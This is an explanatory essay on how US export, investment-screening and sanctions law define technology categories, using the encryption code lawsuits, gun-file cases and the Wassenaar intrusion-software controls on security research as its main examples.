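# Broad technology categories in export, investment and sanctions law: how they grow and whom they capture

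## How security law defines a technology

Governments restrict foreign access to technology that could strengthen a rival's armed forces, spy services or weapons programmes. In the United States, these restrictions come from three bodies of law. Export controls govern goods, software and know-how that leave the country. Investment screening governs cross-border investment in sensitive businesses. Sanctions cut particular people, companies or whole economic sectors off from trade and finance. All three depend on definitions. Before an official can require a licence for "advanced computing" or forbid an investment in "AI systems", the government has to define those terms, and companies, universities and volunteer programmers then have to work out whether the definitions cover their work.

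### Three regimes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian items and of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). For example, an American supplier can easily sell hydraulic fluid to most of the world, but *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, lists it among the goods that need a licence when the buyer is a military body in China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua or Venezuela.

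The United States screens both inbound and outbound investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. A foreign investor who buys into an American company that makes a "critical technology" may have to file with CFIUS before the deal closes. The Treasury Department regulates American investment in China, Hong Kong and Macau. Its rule, which took effect on 2 January 2025, bars American funds from taking an equity stake in a Chinese company that is developing an AI system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

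The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions, and an executive order on Russia lets it freeze the property of anyone who operates in certain sectors of the Russian economy. In November 2024 it listed Nornickel Sfera, a Moscow company, for operating in "the technology sector" (OFAC, 2024). OFAC can also restrict an activity instead of a firm. Its *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* adds IT consultancy and design, IT support and cloud services to a ban on services to Russia.

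### Five ways to mark out a technology

The most exact way to define a technology is a list entry. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of goods, software and technology, and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and a technical description. An engineer with the data sheet can usually tell whether a product matches. Anything within BIS's jurisdiction but off the list is labelled "EAR99". This category is enormous because, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover every item in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign goods with American content above 10 or 25 per cent of their value. Most of these items need no licence for most destinations, but other rules restrict some of them.

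A drafter can instead name a category without describing it technically, as the Russia order does with "the technology sector". Congress did the same in Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which uses the phrase "emerging and foundational technologies" without defining it.

A third way to define a technology is by a number. The U.S. Treasury's outbound investment rule uses compute thresholds, which are based on the number of operations used to train a model. According to the department's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)*, the ban applies above 10^25 operations, or above 10^24 if the developer trained the system mainly on biological sequence data. Above 10^23, the investor must notify the Treasury. A threshold is a clear test for the developer, but the duty falls on the investor, who has to find out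 how much computing a foreign company used.

The remaining methods depend on an item's use or recipient rather than on the item itself. For end-use rules, BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* gives the example of an exporter who knows that an item will be used to make chemical or biological weapons. The exporter needs a licence even if the item is EAR99 and the destination is a friendly country. The Entity List, an end-user rule, names foreign organisations that officials reasonably believe to be involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US security or foreign policy interests. Anyone who wants to supply them needs a licence.

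BIS calls these last two methods catch-all controls. Tongele and colleagues define them as controls that require a licence for items that would otherwise need none, given their ECCN and destination. They apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user, or when BIS has informed the exporter of one. BIS can do that publicly, by adding a name to a list, or privately, by sending an "is-informed letter" to a single company. A rule can also combine methods. The Treasury's ban on investing in Chinese AI covers systems above its compute thresholds, and also systems meant for certain uses, however little computing went into them.

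### Too narrow, too broad

Suppose a country's army fears drones that can carry 10 kilograms of explosives for 100 kilometres. The trade ministry adds a narrow entry to its export control list, covering unmanned aircraft with a payload of at least 10 kilograms and a range of at least 100 kilometres. Exporters can quickly check which of their products are covered, and hobbyists are unaffected. A few months later, a manufacturer releases a drone with a rated payload of 9.9 kilograms, which the entry does not cover.

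The ministry could broaden its definition to "unmanned aircraft, and software and technology for them". This would cover the 9.9-kilogram drone that the first definition missed, but also wedding photographers' quadcopters, crop sprayers, a volunteer group that maintains free autopilot code, and a lecturer who teaches flight control to a class that includes foreign students. The ministry could instead use an end-use test and cover only drones "for military use". The exporter would then have to know what the buyer intends, and a buyer who plans an attack has good reason to lie.

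A definition can be too broad and too narrow at once. In 2018 Congress considered a bill that would have let CFIUS review American companies' joint ventures abroad when those ventures would transfer critical know-how. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a law firm's analysis, describes a consensus that emerged over many hearings that the bill would have covered many harmless ventures but missed identical know-how transferred through an ordinary sale, because its test was the type of deal. Congress turned to export controls instead, since those apply to the technology regardless of the type of contract.

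### How a category grows

Whatever its first wording, a category rarely stays the same size. It can grow in five ways:

1. Amendment: officials change the text. In October 2020 BIS added six emerging technologies to the Commerce Control List in a single rule.
2. Wider reading: officials apply an old term to something new. In 2022 OFAC treated the code of Tornado Cash, a service for mixing cryptocurrency payments, as "property" that it could block.
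3. Borrowing: another law adopts the category by cross-reference. The six technologies of October 2020 also became possible triggers for CFIUS filings.
4. Overtaking: technology advances past a fixed threshold. A developer that doubles its training compute every year gets from the Treasury's 10^23 line to its 10^25 line in under seven years, while the rule stays exactly as it was.
5. Letter: an official applies a control to one firm. In June 2026 a licence requirement of this kind reached two models from the AI developer Anthropic.

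Borrowing is the easiest of these to miss because a law that borrows its definition can expand without being amended. The Treasury's definition of critical technologies, reproduced in the eCFR's *Critical technologies*, consists mostly of references to other agencies' lists, including a large part of the Commerce Control List and whatever BIS controls under Section 1758. So when BIS published its rule in October 2020, the change took effect immediately for both exporters and foreign investors, as Clifford Chance's *Six new Critical Technologies for CFIUS* (2020) notes. A borrowed export control can also determine who must report buying shares. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS Goes Back to the Future* (2020) explains that a mandatory filing depends on whether the American company would need permission to export its technology to the investor, even if nobody plans to export anything.

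BIS can amend export controls very quickly because Congress exempted it from the usual rulemaking process. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them before the final rule binds anyone, and it lets courts strike down arbitrary rules. Under section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review do not apply to BIS's work under the 2018 statute. The usual defence is that a public proposal would give foreign buyers months to stock up. The only remaining requirement is that BIS notify one Senate committee and one House committee in advance, with an explanation.

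The earlier export statute, preserved in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, also contained the exemption, but Congress added that it wanted controls to appear in proposed form, with a meaningful chance to comment, "to the extent practicable". Section 4821 has no such sentence. Congress did require a comment period for technologies that the government identifies under Section 1758, and BIS can ask for comments voluntarily, as it did in July 2024 on two proposed rules about foreign military, intelligence and security users. Tongele and colleagues count about 70 responses, some of which suggested ways to narrow the scope. When a rule takes effect on publication, such suggestions come after it binds people.

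### Who is bound and who is affected

A category captures both people with a legal duty, who must get a licence, file a notice or refuse a deal, and people who have no duty but are still affected. A Chinese company on the Entity List may lose its suppliers, but the licence requirement falls on the suppliers. The Treasury's outbound investment rule binds "U.S. persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents, companies organised in the United States and anyone in the United States. A Chinese start-up that loses its investor has broken no American rule and has nothing to file.

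A vague definition increases the number of people a rule affects beyond those it binds. The Treasury does not plan to publish a list of the Chinese companies that its outbound rule covers. It expects investors to make "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", holds them responsible for facts that such an inquiry would have turned up, and can fine them $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An investor who is unsure about a company therefore has good reason not to invest, even if the rule does not cover that company. No register records those decisions, so the number of people affected is harder to establish than the number bound.

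Researchers most often encounter export law through the deemed export. In the EAR, "technology" means the information needed to develop, make or use an item. BIS treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, whether by showing it or talking about it, as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Brazilian doctoral student in Ohio reads controlled source code on a colleague's screen, the university has exported it to Brazil and needed any licence that a shipment to Brazil would have required. Running the compiled program would not count, because the rule excludes object code, the version that machines execute. The rule also excludes permanent residents of the United States and certain protected individuals, including refugees. BIS's *Deemed Exports* names universities among the typical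 users of these licences.

Without exceptions, that rule would make much ordinary teaching and open-source work impossible. Two exclusions prevent this by removing the material from the EAR's jurisdiction, so no list entry or catch-all control on items applies to it.

The published exclusion covers unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes library copies, open conference talks, posts on public websites, and manuscripts sent to journals if the author means them to become public. Programmers fought for the benefit of this principle in the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s. Open-source projects now rely on it, as does the export guidance of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many of them. BIS still controls two kinds of published material: some encryption software, and files ready to load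 into a machine that makes a gun.

The fundamental research exclusion covers unpublished technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics and that the researchers intend to publish. The results must be of a kind that the field ordinarily shares, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Both companies and universities can qualify. A sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or check it for the sponsor's own confidential information. If a sponsor has a general right to forbid publication, the exclusion does not apply until that restriction lapses.

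Both exclusions have gaps that even careful people can miss. The research exclusion covers a project's results but not the controlled technology used in it. The University of California warns its researchers that they may need a licence even for fundamental research, for instance if they sign a non-disclosure agreement to receive controlled information. BIS also regulates some conduct, so an American who helps a foreign missile or chemical weapons programme may need a licence even if all the information involved is publicly available.

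### The American definition of artificial intelligence

Congress defined AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a statute about coordinating and funding research. The definition, now at 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3) (*National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2024), covers a "machine-based system" that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by humans. Under the definition, such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and then use those models to come up with options for information or action.

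A spam filter meets every part of this definition. Its human-defined objective is to keep junk out of the inbox. It reads incoming mail, which counts as perceiving a virtual environment. It automatically builds a statistical model of junk mail from earlier messages and uses that model to decide whether to deliver or divert each new message.

A thermostat is harder to classify. The old kind, a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a switch, arguably satisfies the definition's opening words, because a person sets 20 degrees and the device makes a decision that influences a real environment. It has no model, however, so it does not fit the sentence that follows. If a lawyer reads that sentence as a requirement, the old thermostat is not AI, but if it only describes typical AI, the thermostat might qualify. A modern thermostat that learns when the household wakes up qualifies on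 either reading. A program of hand-written rules could also qualify without any learning, since Congress defined "machine learning" separately, as one application of AI.

The broad definition of AI in section 9401(3) did no harm in a research statute, where at worst it let a committee discuss devices as simple as thermostats. President Biden adopted it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and added a wider definition of "AI system", which covered any software, hardware, tool or utility that operates "in whole or in part using AI". An entire e-mail service would qualify if its spam filter used AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, which again used section 9401(3), according to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*.

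The broad definition in section 9401(3) was workable in Biden's order because the main reporting duties for developers applied to a much smaller class, "dual-use foundation models". These had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and show, or be easily modified to show, high performance at tasks that pose serious security risks. A licence requirement based directly on section 9401(3) would cover every company that filters its e-mail unless the drafter added exemptions.

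## Encryption software and the right to publish code

Until the end of 1996, the US State Department treated strong encryption software as a weapon because it could stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages. The software was on the United States Munitions List, so exporting it required a licence under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern everything on that list. Officials counted putting a program on the internet as exporting it, since foreigners could download it, and this made the rules a problem for programmers and academics.

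In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

### Snuffle

Daniel Bernstein took the more cautious course of asking before publishing. As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, he noticed that the ITAR controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a message into a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the message. He thought this absurd, because anyone could build a cipher out of a hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to show how. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in his case, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt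 anything until somebody supplied a hash function.

Bernstein wanted to publish an academic paper, the program itself and instructions in English that described the program line by line. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. After he sued in 1995, it conceded that the paper did not need one, but it still claimed control of the English instructions.

While the lawsuit was going on, the government changed the rules. In November 1996 President Clinton ordered, in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), that civilian encryption products moving to the Commerce Control List face special conditions there. Before the move was complete, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996) that the ITAR licensing scheme was unconstitutional. BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, completed the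 move on 30 December.

The move took encryption out of the arms regime, but it helped people like Bernstein very little. Clinton's order stated that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it contained. Exporters could no longer argue that foreign firms already sold the same thing. The new Commerce rules also denied encryption software the exclusions for published material and fundamental research that protected other civilian software. Posting encryption code online counted as exporting it unless the poster took precautions to keep foreigners out. The same code needed a licence on a floppy disk but not in a printed book.

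### The argument in Bernstein

Bernstein added the Commerce Department to his suit, won again before Patel in 1997, and defended that win on appeal. He relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech and on the doctrine of prior restraint. A prior restraint stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts presume it unconstitutional. In May 1999 two of the three appeal judges agreed with him. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, had to show that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme lacked the safeguards that might have made it constitutional.

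Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a computer cannot run it until a compiler translates it into object code. Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, because prose tends to lose the details that matter. Harold Abelson of MIT, one of Bernstein's witnesses, illustrated this with square roots. The definition of a square root does not include a method for finding one, but a few lines of code can describe one: make a guess, average it with the number divided by the guess, and repeat until the answer is good enough.

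The government hardly disputed that cryptographers communicate in code. It argued that the rules targeted what the code can make a computer do. Judge Fletcher answered that source code cannot control a computer until someone compiles it. She added that if any functional element removed constitutional protection, the government could require licenses for ordinary speech once computers obeyed spoken commands, as they now do.

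She then compared the encryption rules with the safeguards the Supreme Court had required of licensing schemes for speech in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. Those were a short fixed deadline, prompt review by a judge, and a requirement that the censor go to court and prove the case for suppression. Under the encryption rules, officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Internal appeals had to end only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the result. Officials judged whether an export was consistent with US national security and foreign policy interests, a test the majority thought left them free to decide as they liked.

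Judge T.G. Nelson dissented, disagreeing with Fletcher about whose use of the code counts. Fletcher had focused on cryptographers, who read it, while Nelson considered everyone else who receives it, most of whom cannot read it and only want to keep their messages secret. He also pointed out that the rules covered encryption hardware but not printed code, which suggested that officials cared about function. In his view, Bernstein could argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own work, but could not have them struck down for everybody.

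The majority stressed that its holding was narrow and that much software is not expressive. Its reasoning depends on people reading the code, so it would be hard to extend to object code or to AI model weights, which are long lists of numbers.

The decision binds no court, though people still quote it as the one that made code speech. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government changed its rules again before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the case went back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. According to a message on the Politech mailing list, a government lawyer promised at a hearing in October 2002 not to enforce them against cryptographers working together at conferences. Patel ruled in 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing, the concrete injury a plaintiff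 needs to sue, according to the case summary *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Brausch, 2016).

### Junger's course

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The ACLU of Ohio, the civil liberties group whose lawyers represented him, writes in *Junger v. Daley* that he also worried the rules might stop him from admitting foreign students. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify his material. It replied that four of his five programs fell under ECCN 5D002, the list entry for encryption software. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence to export the book electronically if it contained such code.

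Junger lost in the trial court, where the judge took much the same view as Nelson. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and nearby states, reversed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

The Sixth Circuit's opinion still stands, unlike the Bernstein opinion, but it decides less. The court treated the code's function as a reason that might justify regulation, rather than treating the licence requirement as a presumptively invalid prior restraint. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rules would reduce them, and the judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech. They did not decide whether it did so here, and sent the case back for the trial court to consider under the rules of 2000.

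### How officials narrowed the rules

Those rules helped programmers more than either appeal did. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect that January, anyone could export public, royalty-free encryption source code without review if they sent the bureau the web address or a copy by the time of export. Authors no longer had to screen downloads, and they could help foreigners who worked with the code. Posting code for anyone to download did not count as knowing that it would reach a forbidden destination. In October 2000 the bureau extended the same treatment to free object code compiled from such source code.

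At that stage published code was still within the EAR, and exporters relied on a conditional licence exception. Since September 2016 it has been outside the EAR once the author has met any notice requirement. BIS then removed most of those requirements in *Export Administration Regulations* (2021). It kept the e-mail notice only where public source code or test versions of encryption software use "non-standard cryptography". BIS expected notices about public encryption software to fall by 80 per cent. Companies that sell encryption products must still classify them, and in some cases report the classification every year.

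Non-standard cryptography means proprietary or unpublished methods, including ciphers or protocols that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. The Linux Foundation's guide for open-source developers, *Non-Standard Cryptography*, says such methods are rare in open-source projects because publishing the code also publishes the cipher. On that reading, the surviving notice duty applies to almost no public code, although BIS wrote it specifically for such code.

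### One project under today's rules

Suppose four volunteers, two in Ohio, one in Kenya and one in Vietnam, write a library that encrypts chat messages with AES, a standard cipher. The library falls under 5D002.

The volunteers start with their code in a private repository. Because it is unpublished, the EAR apply, and sending it to Kenya is an export. BIS's *Encryption items* requires a licence for every destination except Canada, unless a licence exception applies. Most encryption items qualify for an exception, but the volunteers have to check the conditions.

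Then they make the repository public. Because the code is now published and the cipher is standard, the library is no longer subject to the EAR and they don't have to give notice. This would be true even if they charged a royalty on commercial products built with the library. Any free compiled version they offer is also outside the EAR because its source code is public.

A year later a contributor adds a cipher that her employer invented and has never described in public. A cautious project would e-mail the code's web address to BIS and the National Security Agency. It would not need to e-mail them again if it changed the code at that address, but it would if it moved the code to a new one. Projects that send a copy of the code instead must send another each time they change how the encryption works.

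Finally, if a company builds the library into a closed-source app, the library stays outside the EAR, but the app is a new item that the company must assess as a whole.

BIS's guidance makes these steps harder to follow. Its page on *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* still describes public source code as free of the rules "once the email notification" has gone out, and does not mention the 2021 change. Only the regulation is binding, but a volunteer who reads only the guidance would send an e-mail that the law no longer requires. The Linux Foundation has sent notices for many of its projects and posts copies online.

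### Gun files

Later lawsuits applied the free-speech argument to material more obviously dangerous than a chat library. In 2012 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted files for 3D-printing working plastic guns. The State Department warned it in May 2013 that it might have exported technical data without permission, and the group took the files down. It sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order protecting it while the case went on. The trial court refused, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Texas, upheld the refusal without deciding whether the files were protected speech.

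The parties settled in June 2018, and a month later the State Department cleared the files for release. Several states sued to stop the release. In January 2020 the State and Commerce Departments issued two rules moving most such files to Commerce's control, but a court in Washington state blocked the transfer of the files. The block ended on 26 May 2021 (Federal Register, 2021).

The transfer ended Defense Distributed's new suit against the State Department. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the claims as moot. The department no longer regulated the files, so a ruling would not change anything for the group. The group argued that the department still controlled files for fully automatic weapons, but Pitman answered that the complaint did not mention such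 files and that the group had never asked the department about them.

Commerce, meanwhile, kept its own control on machine-ready gun files, through an exception in the eCFR to the exclusion for published material. The exception follows a narrower version of Clinton's functional argument. It leaves out books and discussion about gunsmithing, and it covers files that drive a machine more directly than source code does, so Fletcher's reply that somebody must compile the code first would carry less weight.

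### Library books

Christopher Stagg's New York law firm wanted to teach people how to comply with the ITAR, using examples of military technical data from bookstores and libraries. The ITAR exempt information "in the public domain", but in 2015 the State Department proposed to add that data released without government authorisation does not qualify, and claimed that this had always been the rule. On that view, a lecturer who quoted such data from a library book to an audience that included foreigners risked prosecution. A wilful violation of the ITAR carries up to 20 years in prison.

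In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State*, the trial judge first refused the firm a preliminary injunction because the order it wanted would also have allowed people to publish sensitive data for the first time. In 2020 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, decided the case on a narrower question. It held that the ITAR plainly do not require prior approval to repeat what is already in bookstores and libraries. Collecting such material in one place does not need a licence either, at least for teaching, but changing its technical content would.

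That interpretation ended the lawsuit by making Stagg's constitutional challenge moot. The firm had standing at the start because the government's statements gave it good reason to fear prosecution, but that reason disappeared once the courts rejected those statements. The government cannot now enforce the licence requirement against the firm for the speech it described. The judges did not rule on the firm's complaint that officials may refuse a licence whenever they find refusal "otherwise advisable". The ruling also gives little help to someone in Bernstein's position, who wants to publish something new.

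Encryption controls grew mainly because officials read "export" to include posting code on a web page, and because encryption lost the exclusions that protected other published software. The controls applied to companies selling products, but also to a doctoral student, a law professor and hobbyists who put code online. Officials, rather than courts, did most of the narrowing. The lawsuits may have sped this up, though the government also wanted to promote electronic commerce and let American companies sell abroad. No appeals court decision now in force forbids a licence requirement for publishing encryption code, and BIS still judges licence applications by the test that Fletcher's panel condemned in 1999.

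## Intrusion software and security researchers

In 2013 the governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement added a new kind of software to their export control lists, partly to protect dissidents. The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, had shown that repressive governments were spying on activists with commercial software from Western companies. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes how human rights organisations sued a French company for supplying equipment to the Libyan government, and how the campaign group Privacy International pressed British ministers to restrict such sales. Britain and France then took the problem to the Arrangement.

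The Arrangement is a group of states, 41 at the time, that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Its members include the United States, Russia and nearly every country in the European Union. They change the lists by consensus each December, but the changes take legal effect in a member state only when it writes them into its own law. In the United States, BIS does this by amending the Commerce Control List.

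The 2013 changes covered two kinds of surveillance product. One entry described equipment that taps the main lines of a national or regional network, searches the traffic for personal information and maps the relationships between users. A system has to do all of these things to be covered, and relatively few people objected to this entry. The other entry concerned "intrusion software", and security researchers spent years trying to change it.

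### What the definition covered

Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said in his *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016) that the intended target was commercial hacking software from companies such as Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma/FinFisher in Germany and Vupen in France. The drafters defined such software by what it does instead of naming products. Their definition of intrusion software, reproduced in BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), covers software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", the techniques that computers use to run code safely. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change the "standard execution path" of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

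The entry controlled the systems and software that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software. It did not control intrusion software itself. Otherwise, as Wolf explained, anyone who forwarded an infected e-mail abroad could have become an exporter.

Suppose a security researcher in Oregon finds that a corrupt file makes a popular PDF reader overwrite part of its own memory. To prove that an attacker could use the flaw, she writes an exploit, a small program that takes advantage of it. Hers harmlessly opens the computer's calculator, but it is still intrusion software because it defeats a protective countermeasure and changes the PDF reader's execution path. Operating systems shuffle the location of code in memory to frustrate such attacks, and her exploit defeats this protection by working out where things are. It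 changes the execution path by making the PDF reader run instructions from her file.

The exploit is exempt, but much of the related material is controlled. Her notes on how to build it count as technology for developing intrusion software, and a script that adapts it to each version of the PDF reader counts as software for generating intrusion software. If she e-mails the notes to the German manufacturer so that it can fix the flaw, she exports controlled technology. If she shows them to a Brazilian colleague in her office, she makes a deemed export. She could escape the controls by publishing everything at once, because the published exclusion applies here without the exceptions that encryption authors challenged in court, but that would also tell criminals about the flaw before anyone had fixed it.

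Researchers also cannot simply leave out the exploit. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told Engadget for *Weaponizing code* (2015) that "exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities", and compared claiming a vulnerability without an exploit to a physicist making a claim without an experiment.

Defensive software raised similar problems. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues pointed out in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research…* (2014) that many legitimate programs change how other programs run. Developers use Microsoft's Detours library, which rewrites functions in memory, to patch and monitor software. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the operating system.

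Browser add-ons are one of their weaker examples. They change a browser's execution path but don't normally evade or defeat anything, so they don't meet the first part of the definition. Hot-patching is a stronger example, because some servers need repairs while they are running, and the repair program has to find code whose location the operating system has deliberately obscured.

The definition exempted debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and hypervisors, which run virtual machines. Bratus and colleagues objected that these are finished products, while researchers often work with parts. The part of a debugger that interrupts another program might not count as a debugger if distributed separately.

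### The 2015 proposal

While drafting the American version, Commerce officials began to worry that the technology control could harm government and private cyber defence. In May 2015 BIS took what Wolf called the "unprecedented step" of publishing Wassenaar entries as a proposal for comment rather than as a final rule.

The proposal was still strict. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and removed the usual licence exceptions, apart from some for the US government. Officials would have looked favourably on some applications, such as those to export to most subsidiaries of American companies, but presumed denial for anything with rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities. (A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) BIS could also have demanded parts of an applicant's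 source code. It said the entries included penetration testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses, and "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities.

BIS received more than 260 comments in 60 days, virtually all negative, according to Wolf. Writing for Google, Martin and Willis (2015) predicted that the company would need thousands of licences, "maybe even tens of thousands", because its engineers discuss flaws across borders in e-mails, bug trackers and sometimes in person. BIS had said in published guidance that information about a vulnerability and its causes was not controlled, but Google believed it sometimes would be.

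Symantec and FireEye, which sold security products, complained that the definition covered programs that hook into a system to protect it. Other commenters told BIS that tools for cleaning infected machines also interact with malware. They added that many people who find flaws are self-taught, and that companies often first hear of them when they report one, so a company could hardly get a licence in advance to talk to them.

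Uncertainty about Wassenaar's scope affected research even without an American rule. RCE Security, a security researcher's blog, described a student who felt unable to publish his dissertation in full as a result. The entries covered only non-public material, so publishing it should have been safe.

Members of Congress objected too, 125 of them in a letter to the President's National Security Advisor. At a House hearing in January 2016, Wolf promised that BIS would not finalise the rule as proposed. Ann Ganzer of the State Department said that with the information she now had, "clearly we would have negotiated differently", according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016).

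BIS could have added licence exceptions on its own, but the underlying entry was on a Wassenaar list, and the United States had committed to controlling everything on those lists. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed.

### The 2017 compromise

The American delegation failed to persuade the other members in December 2016. A year later they agreed to narrower language, though not to removal. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), there were three significant changes:

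- The entries for hardware and software now referred to "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of operating or communicating with it. This fits an attacker's console better than a tool that cleans up an infection.
- The software entry no longer covered products that only provide basic updates with the owner's or administrator's authorisation.
- The technology entries no longer covered "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Both terms mean exchanging information with people responsible for fixing the problem, or for coordinating the fix.

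The definition of intrusion software stayed the same. Hinck noted that this left some doubt about legitimate tools that serve neither of the two exempt purposes.

### The American rule since 2022

BIS put the revised entries into an interim rule in October 2021. It drew only 12 comments and took effect on 7 March 2022. The rule came with a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), whose coverage depends mainly on the recipient. For items related to intrusion software, it works roughly like this:

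| Recipient | Does ACE apply? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country | No |
| A government body of a country in Group D, BIS's list of countries that raise security, proliferation or arms embargo concerns | No, apart from some exports to police and incident response teams in places such as Israel and Taiwan |
| A company or private person in China, or in another country on the security or arms embargo parts of that list | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the recipient is a US subsidiary, financial firm, insurer or civilian health institution |
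| Most other recipients | Yes |

Whoever the recipient is, ACE does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without authorisation from its owner, operator or administrator.

The Oregon researcher is now much better off. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) allow her to send the exploit and her notes privately to a foreign manufacturer without a licence, so that it can fix the flaw. She can also teach the technique in a catalogue course open to the public. If she sends her unpublished notes to a friend in Shanghai who studies exploits but isn't responsible for fixing this one, she probably needs a licence, unless the work qualifies as fundamental research. BIS also says that a trainer needs a licence to share controlled material with a Chinese company's security staff if Chinese officials are in the room.

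Researchers therefore have to find out whom they are dealing with. One commenter warned that checking for government ties would discourage work with foreign researchers and "bug bounty hunters", who earn rewards for reporting flaws. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement in its final rule of May 2022 (Federal Register, 2022). The rule also lists which bodies count as governmental, including a telecommunications company in which a government holds 25 per cent of the voting shares.

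BIS estimated that the controls would produce 170 additional licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. Google's prediction for the 2015 version was also an estimate, and Google had reason to guess high. BIS assumed some of the percentages behind its own estimate and counted only the half hour it takes to complete each form, not the time lawyers spend working out whether a form is necessary. When a commenter called the cost a gross underestimate, BIS replied that nobody had supplied a better number.

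### The surveillance trade

Privacy International wanted controls on surveillance exports, but it complained that BIS's 2015 proposal lacked clear protection for research. Its article *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* also reported assurances that exploits were not the intended target. Experts involved in the Wassenaar negotiations told Just Security, a law and policy website, much the same about the intended target.

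Bratus and colleagues also wanted to protect dissidents but proposed another definition. Spyware has to get data off the target's device, so they suggested controlling "exfiltration software", which, roughly, transmits other people's data without their informed permission. This definition would not cover the calculator exploit, which transmits nothing. It would also miss spyware that stores data on the device for someone to collect by hand, but they thought collecting data by hand was impractical for large-scale surveillance.

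BIS eventually used a similar idea in ACE's last condition, which depends on authorisation. A company that sells phone spyware to a police force knows that the phones' owners have not agreed to its use, so a literal reading of the condition would deny the company the exception even when the police belong to a friendly country. A penetration tester has the client's permission and can still use the exception. In 2022 BIS added the same condition to the licence exception for encryption, because sellers could otherwise have avoided it by adding encryption to their products.

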